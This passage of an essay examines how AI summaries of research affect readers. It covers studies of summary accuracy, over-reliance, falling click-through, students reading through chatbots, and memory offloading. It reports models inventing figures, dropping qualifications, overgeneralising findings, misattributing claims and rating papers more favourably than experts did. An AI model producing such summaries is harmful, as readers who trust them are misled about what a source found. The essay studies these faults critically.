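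Reading skill probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Karell and colleagues found that people benefited from ChatGPT's texts at every level of education, while Etkin and colleagues found that skilled readers did worse with summaries. Both findings can be true because the human texts in the history experiments were as short as ChatGPT's, so there was no full-length original from which skilled readers could have learned more.

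### The hybrid paper in ten lines

Suppose our reader learns from the summary that recruits in the trial asked more questions on the two days a week when their teams came in. She would probably remember this well, perhaps better than if she had also read twelve pages about office rents. If a colleague asked her next week what the paper had found, she would know enough to answer.

Suppose a manager asks her whether everyone at the firm should come in on the same two days. To answer well, she needs the half-sentence on page nineteen that limits the main result to staff who had joined in the past year. An eight-page summary, about the length Reder and Anderson used, would have room for it. A ten-line summary might well leave it out, and she could then give the manager bad advice even if she remembered everything she had read correctly.

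She is a practised reader, like the people in the study by Etkin and colleagues who understood less from summaries. Her knowledge of remote work might partly protect her. She has thought a lot about recruits, so the summary could lead her to wonder whether experienced staff benefited too, and she could then search the paper for the answer in a minute or two. A newcomer would be less likely to wonder about this. But our reader might not think of it either, because the summary would seem complete and its result fits what the manager told her last spring.

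She also can't make up the difference by spending more time on the summary. Reder and Anderson's students had several pages to study, but she would know ten lines by heart within a few minutes. To learn more, she would have to, for example, compare the result with her notes or work out why recruits might ask more questions when their team is nearby. That would help her understand the result, but she still wouldn't learn what is on page nineteen.

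Reading the summary and then the paper would take her only a minute longer than reading only the paper. She would know from the start that the trial was about fixed office days and recruits, and could give most of her attention to the pages that explain how it worked. She might still pay less attention to anything the summary hadn't mentioned, including the half-sentence on page nineteen. Profeti and Pinzauti's experiment is too small to settle whether that happens.

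If she reads only the summary and uses the time she saves to read two other papers about recruits, she might learn from one of them that experienced staff gained nothing from fixed days. She would then also know that a second group of researchers had found the same limitation.

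## How accurate are AI summaries, and do readers catch the errors?

Older summarising programs were mostly extractive: they copied out important sentences. Language models write abstractive summaries, in new words, so a reader who asks for a summary of a paper may get sentences that don't match anything in it. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. Copied sentences are less likely to contain factual errors but may not fit together, while new ones read more smoothly but can be wrong.

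### How a model produces a summary

When a paper fits in the model's context window, the app inserts all of it, along with an instruction such as "Summarise this in ten lines." The model writes the summary one token at a time, picking each from those likely to come next given the paper, the instruction and what it has written so far. Nothing in this process compares the summary with the paper's claims unless the model first writes out a list of them. The summary can therefore include a plausible phrase that has no basis in the paper, or leave out a point made in half a sentence on page nineteen.

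The hybrid paper would fit easily. For longer material, such as an archive of reports, developers usually use one of two methods. In the first, the program splits the material into parts, and the model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. Details can be lost in each round, so if each round kept a given limitation 80% of the time, two rounds would keep it only 64% of the time. In the second, called retrieval, the program finds the passages that best match the request, and the model summarises only those. Summaries in search engines often work this way. The one Schott and colleagues tested used only the catalogue entries for the top five results, not the documents themselves.

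### Four faults

In the hybrid paper's trial, recruits asked more questions on fixed office days. The paper also reports that people with long commutes resigned more often. Suppose the trial covered three firms. A summary of the paper could be wrong in four ways.

| Fault | In the paper | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | No figure for the increase in questions | "Recruits asked 30% more questions." |
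| Omission | More resignations among people with long commutes | Nothing about resignations |
| Overgeneralisation | A result from three firms | "Fixed office days help people learn." |
| Lost qualification | "May hold only for staff who joined in the past year" | The same result, with no limit and no "may" |

Omitted limits and overly broad claims often occur together, because removing a limit usually makes a claim broader. They are also hard to notice, since the summary's sentence resembles one in the paper. An invented figure, such as "30%", is easier to catch because a suspicious reader can search the paper for it, whereas with an omission there is nothing to search for.

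### Conclusions that grow

The largest test of overgeneralisation comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They then checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than the original in any of three ways:

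- It replaced a statement about particular people or quantities with a generic one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It moved a result from the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one study became what happens in general.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

In one case, the original abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary from Meta's Llama 3.3 model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a general claim about safety.

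The rates for newer models come from the 100 medical abstracts and measure how often a summary added a broad conclusion that was not in the abstract.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
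| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Setting the models to choose words less randomly helped, but chat app users often can't change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the same odds ratio would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did.

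Some of these changes are minor. If a trial found that coffee "did not" cause extra irregular heartbeats, a summary with "does not" would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also checked only whether claims went beyond the original, not whether the broader claims were true. But our reader wants to know what the hybrid paper found, and a summary that applies a finding about three firms to all firms gets that wrong, even if later research supports the broader claim.

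### Answers about the news

The best-known figures on accuracy come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), such as a link that didn't support the claim beside it, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

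Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a comedy segment as reporting, altered a quotation from it, and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

The subject of the question also mattered. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

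These rates don't apply directly to a summary of the hybrid paper. The assistants had to find their sources as well as summarise them, and many of the problems came from finding and citing sources. The raters may also have been strict, because they worked for broadcasters, which compete with AI assistants for audiences. Still, altered quotations and satire presented as fact are errors by any standard.

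### What has improved since 2025

In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in its later study with the EBU. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but other researchers have tested newer models.

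Strong models now seem to rarely invent things when they have the full text. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a Johannesburg team gave 24 full research papers on a virus and breast cancer to four models and seven experts, with three experts reading each paper. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 written answers. Two smaller models made such errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash in two cases and GPT-5 Nano in seven.

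Omissions were far more common. The team counted 67 for GPT-5 and 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test was demanding because it compared each model's answer with the combined answers of three experts. Many of the missing points were minor, but the more serious ones concerned methods. Models often didn't comment on sample size, for example, and were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors in a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the papers more favourably than the experts did. A summary that leaves out a study's weaknesses can make its result seem firmer than it is, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

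*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on texts ranging from Chinese fiction and popular science to European law. Raters who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On a five-point scale, people's summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for information and faithfulness to the source, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. A reader who judges a summary by how well it reads may therefore prefer the less accurate one.

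Neither experiment counted broad conclusions as Peters and Chin-Yee did, so they don't show whether that fault has become less common. Some evidence suggests it has persisted. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated general scientific claims more highly than experts or the public did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic statements for reporting science, whereas the human respondents disliked them.

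Accuracy also depends on the product. In a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. Labs have released newer models since most of these tests, so made-up facts may now be even rarer, but the remaining faults are mostly the ones readers find hardest to notice.

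### Summaries of several papers at once

Our reader might search for "hybrid work recruits" and get one summary of the top five papers. Combining papers can introduce new kinds of errors, because the model must attribute each claim to the right paper. Schott and colleagues examined such summaries in a search engine for social science. They ran ten queries with each of two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and three of the researchers compared every summary with the catalogue entries it was based on. They sorted the errors into six types.

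| Type of error | Example or explanation | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or unsupported description | "Marriage transfers" where the entry mentioned only marriage | 3 | 3 |
| Guess | A result "may provide contextual insights" into the query | 3 | 0 |
| Missing result | One of the five left out | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong study number | A citation that leads to the wrong study or to none | 0 | 4 |
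| Poor grouping | Unrelated studies summarised together | 0 | 2 |
| Formatting or language | A needless list of topics at the end | 0 | 2 |

Only five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries and two of Llama's were fully correct. Both are small or older models, and ten queries are too few for reliable rates. The list of error types is more useful. Wrong study numbers and poor groupings rarely arise when a model summarises one paper, but they could lead our reader to credit a finding about recruits to a paper that never studied them. The researchers partly caused the guesses by instructing the model to relate each result to the query, which it did even when the entry gave no grounds for a connection.

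### Measuring over-reliance

An error does less harm if the reader notices it. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which of a tool's outputs are wrong. They can then count how many wrong outputs people accept and how many correct ones they reject.

Suppose a reader checks 20 statements from AI summaries, of which 15 are right and 5 are wrong. She accepts 14 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Accepting 80% of the errors is heavy over-reliance, yet she has judged 15 of the 20 statements correctly, counting the one error she rejected. Someone who accepted every statement without reading it would also have been right about 15. A simple accuracy score can therefore hide that a reader's checking achieved nothing.

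Experiments with search tools suggest that many people don't check AI answers enough. Schott and colleagues cite research in which people often didn't verify a language model's fluent answers and did badly on questions the model got wrong.

Many summaries concern matters of opinion, where no answer is plainly wrong. Researchers can then measure influence instead, by asking people for a rating before and after they read the summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, used this formula:

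directional influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction

The direction is +1 for a positive summary and −1 for a negative one. If someone rates a camera 4 out of 5, reads a negative summary and lowers the rating to 2, the influence is (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2. A positive result means the person's rating moved towards the summary. This isn't the same as over-reliance, since it can be sensible to lower a rating after reading that the camera breaks.

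### Influence that readers underestimate

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. Their 278 American participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They first saw Amazon's description of each product. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. The researchers had edited each summary into a positive and a negative version covering the same features, so the summary participants read sometimes agreed with the reviews and sometimes contradicted them.

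The summaries moved people's opinions of a product by an average of 0.64 points on the five-point scale, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. A summary had much more effect if people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same effect in either order. When the two disagreed, people mostly sided with the reviews.

Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it influenced their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". Telling people to be sceptical of AI may not help, because these participants already thought they were discounting the summaries.

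That conclusion needs some caution because Wang and colleagues asked about helpfulness, and a person can find something unhelpful and still know that it affected them. They also planned this comparison only after designing the experiment. The edited summaries were more one-sided than real Amazon summaries, and participants weren't spending money. The effect of placement is more secure because it was part of the original plan.

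Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found something similar for search results. They showed 2,004 American adults an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that drew only on those results but covered just the benefits or just the harms.

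The summaries added no information, yet people's attitudes moved towards them by almost 0.4 points on a six-point scale, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but when harms and benefits were analysed separately, this difference was clear only for harms.

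Every sentence in these summaries could have been accurate, but the summaries left out results that were on the same page. People spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, so the summary probably influenced them by emphasizing one side rather than by holding their attention longer.

People answered immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts. They also couldn't click on any result. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the subject, which suggests that our reader's knowledge of remote work might give her some protection. But familiarity didn't clearly protect people against summaries of harms.

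### Do readers open the cited passages?

In the Amazon experiment, reviews could correct a misleading summary because everyone had to read them. Outside an experiment, readers usually have to open a link to see the source. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The share was about the same in Melumad and Yun's experiment, where ChatGPT's answers came with links. In a study by Schott and colleagues, 30 people used a search engine with expandable AI summaries and rarely expanded even those.

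These figures measure how many people open links, but not how many links each person opens or what they do next. To check a claim, a reader must open the link, find the relevant passage and compare its wording with the summary. In the broadcasters' study, nearly a third of answers had a significant sourcing problem, so readers who are reassured just because an answer has a link will often be wrong. Trust in AI probably discourages checking too. The BBC found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, and almost half of those under 35 do.

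A link also makes unsupported claims easier to catch than omissions. If our reader follows a citation to the paragraph on office days, she can see that the paper gives no figure of 30%, but she won't see the limitation on page nineteen unless the link leads there.

### Compared with what?

People make the same mistakes. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research in which scientists and science reporters often exaggerated findings, and 54% of the 200 abstracts they used already contained the kind of broad conclusion they were counting. In the Johannesburg study, GPT-5 added 62 points that the papers supported but all three experts had missed. Our reader might easily miss half a sentence on page nineteen herself if she read all forty pages on a Friday afternoon.

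An error rate for AI summaries means little without a human error rate for comparison. The AI and human summaries should cover the same text at the same length and for the same purpose. Raters shouldn't know which summary is which, and they should score accuracy separately from style. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured models partly because they measured only which summary people preferred, which rewards smooth writing.

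Raters also need a sensible rule for background knowledge. If a writer explains a technical term that the paper leaves undefined, a rater who accepts only what is in the paper would count the explanation as an invention. Judged that strictly, human-written summaries of popular science scored below the models' average, but their scores recovered once Liu and colleagues checked the added claims against outside sources.

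The choice of which human to compare the AI with matters most. The doctors' digest shows how well specialists can summarise for other specialists, and it is a good standard for developers to aim at. But our reader has no specialist to summarise the hybrid paper for her. She could read the abstract, ask a colleague who skimmed the paper, or skim it herself, and any of these might also lose the limitation. The fairest test for her would give each of these versions to a different group of readers, then ask them whether everyone at a firm should come in on the same two days. That would count only the errors that lead to bad advice, including those the readers didn't notice.

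## Do people read less when a summary is at hand?

Our reader can find out what a summary left out only by opening the paper. Critics worry that people who have a summary no longer do this, and they often treat three separate claims as one: that people open fewer sources when they look something up, that they skip texts a teacher assigned or that they had meant to read, and that they read less overall. Any of these can be true without the others. If our reader opens four fewer web pages about office rents and spends that time reading the hybrid paper, she has opened fewer sources but read just as much.

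### Searches that stop at the summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* compares real Google searches with and without an AI summary. Pew took 68,879 different searches from the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. In April it ran each search again to see whether a summary appeared, and one did for about 18%.

People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to search pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

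The summaries may not have caused all of this, because Google shows them for some kinds of search more than others. A summary appeared for 8% of searches with one or two words, 53% of those with ten or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word such as "who" or "why". Someone who types a full question may want a single fact and stop once they have it, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website. People might therefore have clicked less after asking full questions even without a summary.

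A newer experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoids this problem. Their Chrome extension removed Google's AI summaries for randomly chosen users and left them in place for others. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 1,065 people took part on desktop computers. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches without a click rose by 34.5%. The summaries didn't change clicks on adverts or improve people's experience of searching.

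A fall of that size would turn Pew's 15% into 9%, close to the 8% that Pew observed. The two studies covered different people in different years, so the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that the summaries account for much of the gap Pew found. There is therefore good evidence that people open fewer sources when they see a summary, at least for Google searches on a computer.

It is harder to say how much less people read because of those lost clicks. A person who only wanted the date of a public holiday loses nothing by staying on Google. Our reader might lose more if she searched for "do office days help new recruits", because she might otherwise have opened two reports and noticed that they disagreed. A click also doesn't guarantee reading, since people leave many pages within seconds.

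People in the news business have similar worries about chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas discusses the *Digital News Report 2026*, a large international survey she co-wrote. Only about 4% of respondents in 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

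These are shares of everyone in the survey, including people who never ask a chatbot about the news. Arguedas says the low figure largely reflects how few people use chatbots for news. About 10% of respondents worldwide had done so in the past week. If all of the 4% came from that group, about four in ten of them would click regularly. But people don't always remember what they clicked, and some may give the answer that sounds responsible.

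### Fifteen students and their course readings

Skipping an assigned text is a bigger step than not opening a search result. *Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support* (Fu, Wester and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 undergraduates through eight weeks of an introductory course on AI at an American university. Each week the students had at least two readings, mostly of 5 to 20 pages. For each one, they could write a short reflection or submit a log of a chatbot conversation about it, with at least three requests. All of them chose the chatbot.

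Fu and colleagues collected 838 requests from 239 sessions and sorted them by the kind of thinking involved. Requests for a summary were the most common (30.3%). Students' requests changed as a session went on.

| Request | Understand what the text says | Go beyond the text, e.g. its implications | Check one's own understanding or judge the text | Explain a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.3% | 7.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
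| Second | 53.6% | 32.8% | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| Third | 36.2% | 49.4% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| Fourth or later | 56.9% | 30.2% | 11.2% | 1.7% |

Students typically began by asking for a summary or an explanation. By the third request, almost half were asking about things like the author's assumptions or what the findings might mean for the future. But 72% of sessions ended after that third request, the minimum the assignment required. When students continued, they often finished by asking for the main points again.

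Interviews and written reflections gave a better idea of how students handled the readings. One student admitted putting everything for low-priority classes into AI and barely trying to understand it. Others asked the chatbot whether an article they hadn't read mentioned a certain topic, or what a word meant when it appeared in the chatbot's summary but not in the article. Lead author Chris Yue Fu and colleagues call this reading *through* AI instead of *with* it. Fu said in Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research* that the researchers had not expected it.

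They warn of an "illusion of coverage", in which students feel they have read a paper after seeing only the parts they asked about. Our reader could have this illusion if she asked only whether the hybrid paper discusses recruits. She would learn that it does but miss the finding that people with long commutes resigned more often.

Some students used the chatbot alongside the text. Some skimmed the reading first, and one said this gave them enough knowledge to check the chatbot's answers. Another found that the chatbot explained what an article was about, but that they had to read parts of it to form an opinion. A student with dyslexia used ChatGPT to break down material that they otherwise found much harder to read. Without an AI explanation, someone in that position might give up on the text.

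The habits were fairly stable. Students who mostly asked for help with understanding in the first four weeks tended to do so in the last four, even though the course covered the risks of depending on AI. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025), an earlier analysis of 124 sessions, reported that students drifted towards passive reading over several weeks. The longer study found no such drift, so there is no firm evidence that students became more passive as they grew used to the tools.

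The study can't show how many readings the students skipped. Fu and colleagues recorded what students typed, so someone who read all twenty pages before opening the chatbot could leave the same log as someone who read none. Students got credit for submitting a log, whatever its quality, so three requests were a natural place to stop. Students skipped readings long before chatbots existed, and the study had no group without AI to show whether they skipped more when they had a chatbot. The researchers also left out three students who put in very little effort, so the class as a whole may have been more passive than the results suggest.

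Other studies that Fu and colleagues cite are more encouraging. Pan, Lai and Guo found that students who had a chatbot as a reading companion outside class were more motivated and engaged, although they didn't read significantly better. In India, Prajapati and Das watched students use a phone app that answered questions about a printed textbook. They often moved between the two, and went back to the book to check the app's answers. Both tools were built into a reading task, but a general chatbot will summarise a text for someone who never opens it.

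### Books, news and reports

Plenty of evidence suggests that people read less overall, but most of it has little to do with AI. In June 2026, CBS News' *A third of Americans say they're reading fewer books* reported a poll that asked people to compare their reading for enjoyment with ten years earlier. The third who read less included people of all ages and levels of education. About half of them said they were too busy, and about half blamed distractions. More than a third thought their attention span had got worse. More than half were spending more time on films and television, and many, including nearly two in three of those under 30, were spending more time on social media.

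ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so more than six of those ten years had passed before most people had any such tool. The poll also can't separate the causes people named. Someone who feels too busy to read may also watch more television and find it harder to concentrate, and may not know which of these came first. Few people want a summary of a novel they are enjoying, so if AI summaries replace reading, they should replace more of it for work reports, textbooks and news than for books read for pleasure.

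The decline in reading for pleasure also began long before the poll. The share of 13-year-olds who rarely or never read for fun rose from 8% in 1984 to 29%, according to figures from Rose Horowitch's article in *The Atlantic* that Cal Newport repeats in *Why Reading Matters*. ChatGPT and similar tools have existed for only the last few of the forty years since 1984. Book sales have held steady, but this may be because a small group of keen readers is buying more. Horowitch puts much of the blame on video, according to Daily Nous' *The Demise of Reading?* (2026), and expects the decline to speed up.

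The *Digital News Report* suggests that people mostly use chatbots in addition to their usual news sources. The share of respondents who used one for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% called AI their main source. Users tended to have a strong interest in news. About four in ten asked follow-up questions, and around a third asked for summaries. A follow-up question may well come from someone who has just read an article. But these users could still be reading fewer articles than they did two years ago, and a survey that doesn't track the same people over time would miss this.

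In *CEOs are reading fewer books because of AI* (Brady, 2026), chief executives say they read fewer books and reports because of AI. One, who works in financial services, felt that summaries were losing the nuance and originality of an argument, and had started reading more in the old way. These remarks come from an editor's conversations with an unknown number of people, so they don't show how common the change is. One would expect it among executives, though, since they receive many long reports and have human or AI assistants to shorten them.

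### More text than anyone can read

In *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading*, the information scientist Chirag Shah (2026) compares text to food. For most of history people struggled to produce enough food, and then abundance brought diseases of its own. Shah argues that the same has now happened with text, because generative AI lets people produce it with almost no effort while they can read no more than before. He says that someone has to do the reading, but that the incentives currently reward writing. He doesn't want everyone to write less out of guilt.

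People can skip more texts without reading less. Suppose 40 papers on remote work come out each month and a reader has time for ten. If the number of papers doubles, she will go from reading one in four to one in eight, even though she spends as many hours reading as before. Someone who looked only at the papers she skipped would wrongly conclude that she had become a lazier reader.

Shah's argument is also a reason to want summaries, since nobody can choose well among 80 papers without a quick way to tell them apart. But if authors expect people to read only a summary, they have less reason to keep a report short. They can easily use a model to stretch three pages of findings to thirty, which another model then shortens for the reader. Summaries could therefore add to the excess of text that makes people need them.

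### Using a summary to choose

People have long used short texts, such as abstracts, book reviews and the backs of paperbacks, to decide which longer ones to read. An AI summary can do the same for a report that has no summary of its own. One student in the eight-week study had a chatbot reduce an article to nine points, then picked points four to six as worth pursuing.

A reader who uses summaries to choose papers can read fewer in full and still read more useful ones. Suppose our reader has 20 hours a month, each paper takes her two hours, and eight of the month's 40 papers would be useful to her. If she picked ten at random, she would read two useful ones on average. Reading summaries of all 40, at three minutes each, would take two hours and leave time for nine papers. If the summaries helped her choose well enough that a third of those nine were useful, she would read three useful papers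 instead of two.

In practice, she would already use titles and abstracts to choose papers, so an AI summary would help less than if she picked at random. It would also help only if it mentioned what made the paper useful to her. If she wanted evidence on why people resign, and the summary of the hybrid paper covered only recruits, she would put the paper aside and miss its finding about long commutes. She could reduce this risk by telling the tool what to look for in the paper.

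Readers who use a summary to choose what to read also have to go back to the text at some point. The student who picked out points four to six asked ChatGPT to explain them in more detail, but didn't describe turning to those parts of the article.

### Telling displacement from sorting

Summaries might replace reading, or they might help people choose what to read. Both would reduce clicks, so counting clicks can't distinguish them. If summaries replace reading, people who have them should spend less time on full texts and get no better at choosing them. If summaries help people choose, people should open fewer texts but pick more relevant ones and read further into them.

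Agarwal and Sen's method comes close to what such a test needs. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the public registration of their experiment, describes a plan to record people's clicks and what they do on the websites they then visit. It also includes a third group, who get a version of Google with more AI. But the experiment covers only two weeks of searching, and our reader gets most of her forty-page papers by means other than search.

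A fuller experiment could recruit several hundred people who read reports for work and randomly give half of them a reading app with summaries and the other half the same app without. It should randomize by person rather than by text, because someone who had summaries for only half of her papers might skip those papers and spend the extra time on the others, and her total reading would look unchanged. The app would log how long each person spent on each full text and how far they got. Participants would also need to report what they read on paper or in other apps, so that reading they had moved elsewhere wouldn't be mistaken for a drop in reading.

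Everyone would receive the same 40 or so new reports each month. Before the month began, specialists would mark the reports that mattered for each person's work, without knowing which group that person was in. The researchers could then see whether people with summaries spent more of their reading time on those reports, and whether they missed any because the summary had left out the relevant part.

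People with a summary tool might well read for fewer hours but choose better what to read. To judge whether the better choices made up for the lost reading, the researchers would have to test what each group knew about the important reports some weeks later. The experiment should also run for at least six months, because people may try a new summary tool on everything at first, and those who have just lost one may take a while to go back to reading.

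## What happens to a reader's own memory and skill?

Our reader started taking notes on remote work so that she wouldn't have to remember everything. A tool that searches those notes and summarises new papers lets her hand over much more. As a result, she may later remember less of what she reads or get worse at reading without help.

### Why people hand over mental work

Cognitive offloading includes setting a phone reminder and even tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert explain it through metacognition, people's judgements about their own thinking. Someone facing a task estimates how well they would do it with and without an aid, then decides whether to use it.

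These estimates can be wrong. If our reader underrates her memory, she will look up things she already knows, and if she overrates it, she may not write down a figure she needs. Habit also affects when people look things up. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes a study in which some people answered hard trivia questions with Google and others from memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could use Google. Of those who had used Google for the hard questions, 30% didn't try to answer even one easy question from memory.

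A notebook stores facts and a calculator does sums, but AI can also summarise, analyse and make decisions. Risko told Time (2026) that AI was starting to "creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". Most research on offloading covers simpler cases, such as storing words, facts or pictures.

### Remembering what a computer will keep

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on how computers affect memory. In one, people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Later, the half who expected erasure recalled about 30% of the statements, and the other half recalled about 20%. Asking people to try to remember the statements made no significant difference.

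In another experiment, the computer saved each statement in a named folder. People could name the right folder for 49% of the statements but recalled only 23% of the statements themselves. This suggests that they remembered where to look better than what they had read, although the comparison favours the folders because people got a word from the statement as a hint only when naming its folder.

The failed replications concern only the first experiment, though critics sometimes cite them to dismiss all of this work. In it, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words such as "Google". Sparrow and colleagues took this as a sign that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

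An international team repeated 21 social science studies from *Science* and *Nature*, and failed to replicate this experiment. The team got a similar result for 62% of the studies, according to McGill University. In the replication, the colour-naming difference went in the original direction but was not significant, according to FORRT's replication entry *Google Effects on Memory*.

Sparrow objected that the team had changed the method. For example, people in the original experiment had to memorise a new six-digit number before each word, while the team gave its participants only one number for a whole block of words. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports another attempt, in Germany, which followed most of her advice and also found no effect. The results were about five times more likely if the effect didn't exist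 than if it did.

The result about saved and erased statements has held up better. Other researchers later reproduced it in two experiments, although in the first experiment it appeared only after a practice round had shown people that saving worked. So our reader may remember less of a paper if she trusts her app to find it again than if the app has lost her notes before.

### What happens to the effort people save

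Saving a file can help people remember what they study next. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments by Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone. In one, 20 students studied a file of ten nouns for 20 seconds, either saved or closed it, and then studied a second file. They remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first. In another, 48 students showed the same benefit, except when they had heard that the saved file might be lost.

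Our reader might therefore take in more of the hybrid paper if she knows her notes on the previous one are safe. But saving one list of nouns probably helped because it was easy to confuse with the other. Storm and Stone found no benefit when the first file contained too little to interfere with the second. Two papers on different aspects of remote work may not interfere much with each other either.

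Storm's newer research, with Craig Fellers, is less encouraging. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes two experiments in which people did a word task while remembering two extra instructions, such as pressing the space bar whenever a word had three syllables. Some had an on-screen reminder for one of the instructions. They almost never forgot that one, but they did no better on the other than people without a reminder, and in the second experiment they did worse. When the reminder disappeared, they remembered fewer instructions than people who had never had one. Fellers and Storm concluded that the reminder had kept them from practicing.

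*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) measured what people gained and lost in the same task. In the study, 172 students copied patterns of 12 pictures on a tablet by dragging each picture into place. The tablet never showed the original and the copy together, so students could either memorise several pictures at once or keep going back to look. For half the students, the original appeared only after a two-second wait.

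The short wait made students open the original less often, an average of 2.3 times per pattern compared with 3.6 for students who could look freely. Those who could look freely finished faster, in 49 seconds rather than 55 (not counting the waits), and made no more errors. But in a surprise test later in the session, they put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

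In a second experiment, with eight pictures per pattern, Grinschgl and colleagues told half the students about the memory test in advance. These students went back to the original less often and remembered more. Among students who could look freely, those who knew about the test placed 5.2 pictures correctly, against 4.2 for those who didn't. In a third experiment, some students had to offload as much as possible. Those among them who expected a test still made up for almost all of the harm to their memory.

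This seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, where asking people to remember made no difference. But that experiment had only about 60 participants, so it could easily have missed a benefit. If our reader knows she will have to explain the hybrid paper at a meeting, she may remember it well even with a tool open. She is more likely to forget the papers she saves with no use in mind.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

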